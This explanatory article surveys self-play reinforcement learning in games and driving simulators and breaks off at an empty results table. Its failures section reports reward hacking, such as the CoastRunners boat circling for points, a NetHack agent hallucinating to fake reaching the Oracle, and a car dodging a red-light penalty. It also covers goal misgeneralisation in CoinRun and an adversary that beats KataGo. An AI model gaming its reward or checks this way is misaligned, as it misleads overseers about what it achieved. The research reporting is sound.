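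StarCraft II is a strategy game in which an early attack may beat a player who invests in the economy, a strong defence may beat the early attack, and investment may beat the defence. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues presented in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. DeepMind then trained a league of 12 agents for 44 days:

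- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played against themselves and against past members of the league, most often those that still beat them.
- Three main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents.
- Six league exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the league as a whole.

AlphaStar's training program regularly saved frozen copies of its agents as future opponents. An exploiter agent only needed to find one trick that beat the main agents, which then had to learn to counter it. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players with each StarCraft II race, which put it among the best but did not show that it was better than all of them.

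Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent from Sony, had to win without driving dangerously. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues described its reward function in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022). The agent earned reward for progress along the track and for overtaking, and lost it for leaving the track or hitting a wall. It also received a penalty for any collision with another car, whoever caused it, and a second penalty for running into the car ahead, which increased with the difference in speed.

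In real racing, stewards decide case by case whether a driver was to blame, and no formula reproduces their judgement. If the penalties are too small, the car learns to push rivals aside. If they are too large, it learns to give way whenever another car comes near. In July 2021, four Sophy cars raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers. Sophy lapped faster alone on the track but lost the team race 86–70. The developers changed the network, the rewards and the mix of training opponents, and Sophy won 104–52 in October.

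### Stratego

In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces and can see where the opponent's pieces stand, but learns a piece's rank only when it fights. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the game has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states. Google DeepMind (2022) trained its agent DeepNash without search to approach a Nash equilibrium. DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform.

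An academic team then surpassed the best human players at far lower cost. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training its agent, Ataraxos, at a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), which relays Ars Technica's reporting. DeepNash played about 34 times as many. Training used 16 graphics processors (GPUs) for one week, plus four more for four days on a second network.

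The second network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are from how they have moved. Before each move, Ataraxos draws plausible arrangements of those pieces, simulates how each candidate move would turn out, and uses the results to choose. During training, the program changed its policy in large steps at first and smaller ones later, to prevent cycling.

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. According to *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, Ataraxos kept the same strategy throughout, while Niemeijer could look for its weaknesses from game to game. This makes the result stronger evidence that the policy is close to equilibrium than the same score against 20 different opponents would be, because a skilled opponent can learn to exploit a policy that is far from equilibrium. But 20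 games are too few to rule out a weakness that takes longer to find.

### Generals.io

Each player in Generals.io starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. The two players build up armies, spread across the map and try to capture each other's general. They see only their own cells and the neighbouring ones, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. Both players move at the same time, and each turn lasts half a second.

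In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) asked whether an agent for such a game needs leagues, human data or hand-designed rewards. They used PPO to train a network of 15 million parameters for seven days on four GPUs. The network played only against its current self. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other reward, although an average self-play game lasted about 730 turns. Training up to the version they later deployed covered roughly 80 billion recorded turns, counting each player's separately.

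The designers still contributed knowledge in other ways. When the generals are at their normal distance, an untrained agent that moves at random almost never captures one, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The designers therefore started training with the generals 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the gap in five stages. They also gave the network a prepared memory as input, which included things such as enemy armies that had vanished from view.

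The team entered the agent on the game's public ladder for two months in 2026. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. Against the two highest-rated humans, in a record that runs to September, it won 189–67 and 32–18. The first score is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the second is less decisive, since the 95% lower bound on the agent's true win rate against that player is just 51%. As with Ataraxos, the agent did not change during these games, and the first player had 256 games to find a weakness. Some of the margin may come from speed, because the agent picks a move in about 32 milliseconds and never tires.

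Straka and colleagues also recalculated ratings from all 173,776 ranked games in the two months. The agent came first under every setting, but the certainty of its lead depended on the rating model. Under one model, it had a 98 to 99% chance of being better than every regular player, but this fell to between 65 and 72% when the team assumed that ratings become less certain while a player is inactive.

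### Which ingredients mattered

Straka and colleagues removed or varied parts of the Generals.io recipe to measure what each contributed.

| Ingredient | What the comparison found |
|---|---|
| Averaging the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 rounds | Weaker at first, then stronger than the latest network in every comparison from round 4,000 on: 65 Elo points on average and 32 at the end |
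| Training only on the steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative | 150 to 250 points stronger after 24 hours |
| Extra potential-based rewards for land and army | 150 points stronger after 24 hours, 90 after 48 |
| Shape of the schedules for learning rate and randomness | Three versions, one run each, ended at a similar level |

The first result fits the idea that an average policy is safer than the latest one. The averaged parameters may preserve replies to opponents that the newest network no longer faces. However, averaging a neural network's parameters is not the same as averaging policies, so the theorem on average policies does not explain the gain.

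Training on only some of the steps mainly saved time. In many positions the game was already decided, so the advantages were close to zero and there was little to learn. A round took about 9 seconds when the program kept a quarter of the steps and 20 seconds when it kept them all, but the versions learned about equally fast per game turn. The team chose to keep a quarter for the final agent. However, one of the five test runs with that fraction went badly, and its benefit was not statistically significant.

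The extra rewards sped up learning without changing which policy was best. After 48 hours, runs with and without them performed equally well in two of four pairs, but the runs with extra rewards were still far ahead in the other two. The final agent trained on about ten times as many turns, and Straka and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the lead keeps shrinking with more training. A win-or-loss reward may therefore be enough only when training is long.

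The same applies to the simple opponent pool. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a long-held assumption that algorithms built on game theory would clearly beat general policy-gradient methods in games with hidden information. A study by Rudolph and colleagues found that well-tuned policy gradients matched or beat those algorithms on standard test games, and the Stratego and Generals.io agents extend this finding to large games. These results don't show that AlphaStar would have succeeded without its league, because nobody has tested it without the league in the same game and with the same computing budget.

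### What games supply that roads and workplaces do not

A game's simulator can be the real environment. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games in their simulator, and every cell of the board matched the official engine's after each of 3.9 million turns. The measured error, e in the simulation lemma, was therefore zero. Driving has no official engine that could be used to check every moment of a simulated trip.

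A game can be restarted freely and training can begin from any position, so the Generals.io team could place the generals a few cells apart. With random moves, their simulator ran 42.8 million turns a second on one GPU, or about 248 days of play at normal speed every second. Gran Turismo was less convenient because it ran only on PlayStation consoles and in real time, but a crash still damaged nothing.

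Finally, players agree on who has won a game. For cars and robots, designers have to choose a collision penalty, or decide whether a warehouse robot that finishes its shift but frightens its co-workers has done well. Sophy's penalties show how easily a game can lose this advantage. The finishing order was clear, but people could disagree about what counted as acceptable driving, so the designers had to approximate it with a formula.

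### Playing with people instead of against them

The theory of self-play is much weaker when the players share an interest. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and each must pull to the left or the right. Each scores 1 if both pull to their own left or both to their own right, and −10 if they choose differently and collide. Both conventions are equilibria. Two copies of an agent that train together may settle on left and score 1 every time. If 90% of people in the area pull right, the same agent averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.9 when it meets them, and its training would not have revealed the problem.

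In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who has learned one equilibrium can meet an opponent who has learned another, and both policies keep their guarantees. This may not hold when players share interests or when there are more than two of them. OpenAI Five's characters did cooperate, but with copies of themselves that had learned the same habits.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained agents to play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, by self-play without human data. The agent became superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full seven-player game the same approach produced an agent whose style of play did not fit with that of agents trained on human games. Meta's later Diplomacy agent, Cicero, learned from human games and used a language model to negotiate.

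In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested how well trained agents cooperate with people. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Agents trained by self-play worked very well with their own copies and much worse with people. The team also trained an agent alongside a network that imitated human players, and this agent generally cooperated better with people. Training it this way required recordings of people, which self-play in Go does not need. Drivers at a junction also share a goal, which is to avoid a crash, so a driving policy trained by self-play can be excellent among its own copies and still misjudge what a human driver will do.

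## Experiments that expose failures in trained agents

A policy can do well in training and still have a serious fault. For example, an agent trained with copies of itself may do badly when paired with a person. Researchers have exposed three kinds of fault in experiments, each of which needs a different remedy. In reward hacking, the agent scores highly in a way its designers did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. The third fault is vulnerability to adversarial attack, in which somebody trains an opponent to steer a strong agent into situations it handles badly.

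### Reward hacking

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which players also earn points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent with the game's score as its reward, assuming that a high score would mean a finished race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly. It caught fire, rammed other boats and travelled the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the score was hackable because it ranked circling above finishing. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, add that nobody could have found the fault by reading the reward function alone, because the fault also depended on the lagoon and the layout of the targets.

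In 2017 another team tried to learn the reward from human judgments instead of writing it by hand. People compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from only one angle, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The team solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Language models that learn from human ratings can have the same weakness, because raters reward whatever looks right to them.

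*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 such surprises from across machine learning, including 16 newly recounted by the scientists involved. It separates flawed rewards from flawed environments, though it notes that the two overlap. Both flaws occurred in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test of teamwork in small battles. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including the regrowing energy shields that protect one of the game's races. The agents learned to wear the shields down, wait for them to recover and attack again, instead of destroying the enemy. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, they gained reward for progress and lost none when it was undone. A potential-based reward would have taken points away as the shields regrew.

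In other runs of the same benchmark, without these extra rewards, the agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle for them. Because the score rose, the researchers at first thought training was going well. The designers changed the environment rather than the reward, because the reward for winning was reasonable.

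Agents also exploit flaws in physics simulators. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders first learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever, because the playing area had no edge. After the designers enclosed the area, the hiders found an angle at which they could push ramps out through its walls. The seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. A policy that relied on such a bug would fail on a real robot.

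A learned simulator can contain loopholes that the real environment lacks. One team trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside that imitation. The agent discovered ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs. These movements didn't have that effect in the real game, so the policy did well in the simulator but failed outside it.

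Greater ability can make hacking more likely. In the dungeon game NetHack, one benchmark task is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. An agent given extra rewards based on a language model's judgement of progress succeeded in 40% of attempts, which no earlier method had managed. The researchers found that it never went down. It killed and ate a yellow mould on the first level, which made it hallucinate, so that monsters appeared to change shape at random. Eventually a monster beside it looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked the task counted this as success. The researchers suspect that earlier agents missed the trick because they explored less well.

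Starting from human behaviour does not reliably prevent hacking either. OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent to imitate people in online videos and then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent learned to click on a recipe and close its inventory at the right moment, which made the item appear but left it unusable. This did not happen when the team started with a version trained only on the first few minutes of human games, perhaps because that version had a stronger habit of making basic tools properly.

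### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt, and the coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the far right. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere the character could reach.

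Once the coin had moved, the agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The reward function contained no mistake, but going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so training favoured neither. This failure differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well under its reward function, because these agents scored badly under theirs.

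The same could happen to a driving policy. Suppose that in every training drive the car ahead moves off just as the light turns green. A policy that follows the car ahead would score as well in training as one that obeys the light, but it would also follow that car through a red light.

An agent can collect a misplaced coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with that of an agent that ignores the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) found the same fault with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. However, Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than agents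 that couldn't see it would have, so they may have learned a little about it.

"Go right" describes what the agents did, and Shah and colleagues do not require a network to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agents were instead heading for the wall next to where the coin had always been. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. Yet the value function's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and correcting one might not have corrected the other.

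Moving the coin during training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and more variation helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. However, a little variation was not always enough. In a maze with cheese in the upper right corner as the reward, agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese's position had varied over a fairly large region during training.

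The designer also has to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples while monsters chased it, in episodes of 25 steps. Monsters were almost always present in these short episodes, so collecting shields was useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and gathered fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. A designer who thought only about varying the maps would have missed the problem, and a driving policy trained on short scenes could develop a similar fault.

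Armstrong and colleagues tried to detect the ambiguity automatically. Their program explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the training levels. A person looked at a picture of each and picked the right one. After further training with that function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is a proprietary product of Aligned AI, where several of the researchers worked. It needed access to levels where the two goals led to different behavior, which a designer may not have before release.

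### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play and tree search, much as AlphaZero does. It was the strongest open-source Go program available when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. They kept KataGo fixed and trained the adversary on games against it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained adversary would almost always lose, it first played early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones with deeper search.

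The first adversary needed only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues stopped this attack completely with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and then attacked the patched program.

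The second adversary used about 14% of KataGo's training compute and found a more serious fault. It places a small group of stones, lures KataGo into forming a ring around them, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changes this estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 search visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The team also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, each taken from the last point where it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing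 move in all five.

The adversary itself plays Go poorly. According to *Human games*, the team's collection of game records, a novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. KataGo beats strong humans, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary. The adversary had trained only to exploit KataGo, and the novice did not make KataGo's mistake. The adversary also planned as if the novice were KataGo, which may have weakened its play, but the team doubts that a better model of the novice would have let it win.

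People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on a public Go server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the trick was under way. The new versions soon beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer to see whether the usual kind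 of neural network caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on attack positions | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% at 65,536 visits |
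| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All these attackers used variants of the ring. A human would find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but training on some of them did not protect the programs from new ones. The team also found a new trick against the December 2023 version, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, says this suggests how hard it is to secure a system against changing tactics.

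The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the nine-round program's compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096 visits. Stopping any fixed attack also took little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so a faster way of generating attacks might eventually produce a robust program. Because the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only opponents of equal strength may never encounter the positions that would correct its mistake.

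KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used these exploits before them. The long series that the Stratego and Generals.io agents played against top players are therefore weak evidence that those agents have no similar flaw.

### Whether the cases are contrived

The experimenters arranged many of these failures. Langosco and colleagues chose where to put the coin, and Wang and colleagues let their attacker practise against an opponent that could not adapt. *AI Finds A Way* collects surprising results and leaves out ordinary training runs. Many of the faults were easy to fix once somebody noticed them.

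But researchers often found failures without looking for them. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an ordinary benchmark, and Dharna and colleagues mostly excluded demonstrations staged to provoke bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues deliberately misled an agent in one of their examples, but they had not designed the agent to be misled. Another team had built it to learn by watching others, and it had practised visiting coloured spheres in the correct order beside an expert that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses.

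The easy fixes are only partly reassuring, because the scores in the StarCraft and NetHack cases looked like success, and the researchers discovered the faults only by watching what the agents did. Similar faults can also occur in physical hardware. *AI Finds A Way* includes a case from 2002 in which an evolutionary search, which is not reinforcement learning, was supposed to design an oscillator on a real circuit board. It instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers and used them as its output.

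The objection is right that these examples don't show how common failures are. Estimating that would take a representative sample, although a single example is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The 26 cases come from an unknown number of training runs, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The CoinRun percentages depend on where the experimenters put the coins, and KataGo's 97% loss rate applies only against that adversary.

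### Who would play the adversary on a road

Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in driverless cars could have dire consequences, but they did not test any vehicles and accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Ordinary drivers also differ from KataGo's adversary because they do not want to crash and cannot practise against a frozen copy of the car's software.

It is hard to design a useful adversary for a driving simulator. If the adversary is rewarded only for making the car fail, it can ram the car, which reveals nothing about the car's policy. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) demonstrates this problem in a coin-collecting game where the agents have shared interests. An ordinary adversary collected no coins, and every agent paired with it scored zero, however good that agent was. In the paper's alternative, the adversary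 must still act rationally in its own interest, and this version found real weaknesses.

Some people might attack a driverless car on purpose. Pelrine's games suggest that a person could learn a trick from a published example, and the trick would probably work on every car in a fleet that runs the same software. But chance can also expose a weakness, and the CoinRun agents failed without any opponent. Testers can therefore search for situations that a car handles badly instead of training another driver to attack it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which needs no further training to find settings in which an existing agent does badly.

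Ordinary use exposes the failures an adversary can find only if the situations that trigger them arise often enough. Years of public Go play apparently did not expose the ring trick, but ordinary driving may expose a comparable failure in a fleet of cars. If a policy fails in an arrangement of traffic that occurs by chance once in 10 million miles, a million miles of test driving would have roughly a one in ten chance of encountering it, while a fleet that drives two million miles a week would encounter it about every five weeks. An adversarial search might find the failure before release if the simulator can produce that arrangement, but engineers would still need data from real traffic to learn whether it occurs once in 10 million miles or once in 10 billion.

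## Training driving policies in simulators

A driving policy needs to cover far more than 10 million miles in a simulator to practise for a traffic situation that occurs once in 10 million miles. Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple, covers 10 million miles in under three hours. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a policy entirely by self-play, without recordings of human drivers. The simulated cars travelled 1.6 billion km, about a billion miles, in under ten days on one computer with eight GPUs. The run costs less than $8,000 at the cloud prices the team quotes.

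The policy only plans and steers. The simulator gives it the positions of other road users as numbers, so these results don't show whether a car could find them with its cameras.

### How Gigaflow works

Gigaflow runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. It places the road users at random on one of eight synthetic town maps, which it stretches, skews or mirrors for variety, and gives each road user a destination and up to three waypoints. Merges, jams and standoffs at junctions arise without scripting because many road users are trying to reach different places.

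Every 0.3 seconds, each road user observes:

- its own speed, steering angle, acceleration, size and position in the lane
- the nearby road edges, and the lanes up to 200 m away, with the distance left to its goal
- nearby stop lines and traffic lights
- the position, direction, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users

It then chooses one of 12 actions, each of which combines a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration. The reward function adds up these terms:

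| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s), with w between 0 and 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w, with w between 0 and 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −w, with w between 0 and 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or swerving harshly | up to −0.1 per step for each limit exceeded |
| Lane position and direction, forward motion, reversing, time taken | mostly small amounts per second |

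The simulator randomly sets most of the reward weights for each road user in each episode. A driver with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point for a crash at 10 m/s, as much as it gains by reaching one waypoint. A driver with a weight of 3 loses 4 points for the same crash. Some drivers lose about 0.28 points per second for driving against traffic at 10 m/s, while others lose a thousandth of that.

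The policy receives its own weights as an input, so a single network learns a whole range of driving styles, and engineers can pick a cautious style after training by setting the weights. It also receives its own dimensions, which range from those of a pedestrian to those of a large vehicle. It doesn't receive other drivers' weights or destinations, and has to cope with whatever they do. To make this harder, the simulator sometimes hides other vehicles from up to 5% of drivers and causes up to 10% to brake sharply for no reason.

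Even the most cautious setting penalizes crashes only modestly. The discount factor is 0.999 per step, so reaching a waypoint three seconds sooner is worth about 0.01 points. On these two terms alone, it would be worth taking a 1 in 400 risk of a crash with a 4-point penalty to save those three seconds. Waiting at a red light also delays later rewards, which lowers their value. The team kept every red light in training to 10 seconds or less because some drivers would otherwise have learned to run them.

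All road users share one policy network, trained with PPO, the clipped policy-gradient method. The policy and its value function have about three million parameters each, which is small enough to make 7.4 million decisions a second. Like the Generals.io team, the designers discard steps that the network would learn little from, in this case every step whose advantage is smaller in magnitude than 1% of a running average of the largest advantages. This removes about 80% of the steps and raises the training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second. In shorter runs, a version without the filter also scored lower on one benchmark and ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals.

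Once the policy had improved, simulator bugs caused most of the remaining crashes. The team watched recordings of these crashes and fixed the causes one by one. In some cases, rounding errors in the map files had left gaps of less than a millimetre between lanes, and the simulator recorded cars that touched these gaps as having left the road.

### Benchmark scores and recorded collisions

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the same policy in three simulators it had not trained in. In CARLA, an open-source simulator, a car follows routes of 1 to 3 km past staged hazards. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each violation. NuPlan and Waymo's Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds based on recorded traffic.

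| Test | Gigaflow | Best rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The rivals had been trained or designed for the benchmark they were tested on, while Gigaflow's policy was trained without the real maps or the recorded traffic. On nuPlan it also scored slightly higher than the hand-written planner that had outscored *CaRL*'s reward-trained policy. The Waymax score is calculated with the team's own formula, which gives the recorded human drivers at most 99.07, and at that level the test can hardly distinguish a good driver from a better one.

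The team attributes most of the policy's recorded collisions to causes other than its driving. In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or an impossible starting position, such as another road user inside the car's outline. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving away, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The benchmark's own vehicles caused 104 of them, for example by swerving into the car, and 78 scenes started with the car already touching something. The policy could have avoided only five. In CARLA, the team attributes 33% of violations to gridlock among the simulator's own cars, 20% to pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road, and 16% to imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights. The team sorted these cases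 itself, but it published videos of all of them.

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) beat the nuPlan score with a policy that scored 94.19. They trained it by self-play at Applied Intuition, which sells software for autonomous vehicles. The comparison slightly favours their policy because it trained on nuPlan's maps. They criticise Gigaflow for using variants of a few synthetic maps and for leaving out roadworks, crash scenes and jaywalkers, which means its policy gets no practice with them. Their own simulator adds these situations by rule.

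### The meaning of 17.5 years between incidents

In Gigaflow's best-known result, its cars averaged 17.5 years of non-stop driving, or just over 3 million km, between incidents. Their average speed was about 20 km/h, including waits at lights. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, and a study that found one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

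The test conditions were much easier than real traffic. Each simulated world held 50 cars, all running the same policy with its weights set for caution. The team removed the random variation in how the cars responded to commands, switched to the normal traffic-light system and let the policy decide 15 times a second instead of about three. It also made every car appear 10 cm larger to the others to add a safety margin. Only collisions and departures from the road counted as incidents, so a car could run a red light without ending its streak.

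The comparison makes the simulated cars look worse in one way, because every touch counted, while people don't report every scrape to the police. But human drivers share the road with drunk, distracted and impatient people. The 17.5 years show only that careful copies of one policy almost never hit each other, which would be true even if they all shared a habit that baffled human drivers.

### A second team's attempt

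In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia followed Gigaflow's approach. They hope to put a self-play policy on the road there. They trained in PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. They tried two network designs, each about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. These scored 30 and 29 on CARLA's official test routes, against 93 for Gigaflow.

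The gap doesn't cast much doubt on Gigaflow's result, because the two projects differed in so many ways. The Tartu networks trained on 630 and 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 years for Gigaflow. They also hadn't trained on CARLA's maps, while Gigaflow had trained on variants of them. The experiment does show that self-play driving can fail badly when another team sets it up, and the Tartu team looked closely at how it failed.

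The better driver of the two, a transformer, hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did. Its main problem was that it often ran red lights and stop signs. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of its red-light violations, and in about 84% the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. Their simulator penalised a car for touching the line on red, while CARLA penalises it for not having fully entered the junction when the light changes.

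The other 16% were reward hacking. The penalty was meant to discourage entering a junction on red, but the car incurred it only by touching the stop line, which covered just the lane leading into the junction. The car pulled into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through on red without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues suggest also penalizing the car for driving through the junction while the light is red. They can't explain why Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights in CARLA, since its lights and penalties seem to have worked in much the same way.

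The team also reviewed 117 stop-sign violations:

- In 62%, there was no other vehicle that the car needed to give way to.
- In 24%, the car did give way, but stopped before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

These failures occurred because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. The team therefore did not penalise cars for driving past either, and the cars learned to stop at the signs only when a collision threatened.

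Different collision weights did produce different drivers, as intended. Late in training, cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs include such a car. Domain randomisation was also essential. The networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without giving the policy this information.

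### Conventions that people do not share

Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The two would have collided if neither had changed speed. Both cars ran the trained policy, and they never crashed. But in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, although under the human rule the car on the side road should. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter, so the policy was not relying on them to settle which car went first.

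A human driver on the main road would expect to keep going, but the policy's copies often let it in from a side road, so it might pull out in front of the human. It also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians who were waiting at crossings, and drove in front of 15% of those already walking across.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point to a weakness that self-play also showed in Diplomacy, where copies of an agent settled on habits that did not suit partners trained on human games. If a driving policy is rewarded only for arriving safely, it may even learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

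One remedy is to add more reward terms, as Gigaflow's designers did for lane position, direction and reversing. But each human habit then needs its own formula, and some are hard to write. For example, Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way to check automatically whether a car gave way at a line.

### Adding 30 minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues kept the reward very simple, with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and took the habits from recordings. They first trained a small network, the anchor, to copy 30 minutes of driving recorded by Waymo's cars. They then froze it and trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for behaving differently from the anchor. Training minimises

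PPO loss + λ × average of [ sum over actions of τ(a | o) × log( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ) ]

Here τ(a | o) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a after observation o, π(a | o) is the policy's probability for it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the anchor and the policy give every action the same probability. If the anchor brakes with probability 0.8 and holds its speed with probability 0.2, a policy that gives each action 0.5 has a divergence of 0.19, while one that brakes with probability 0.1 has a divergence of 1.36. The average covers the situations that the policy reaches during self-play, so the anchor also influences it in situations that the recorded drivers never encountered.

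The team tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users replayed recorded human movements.

| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal with no incident |
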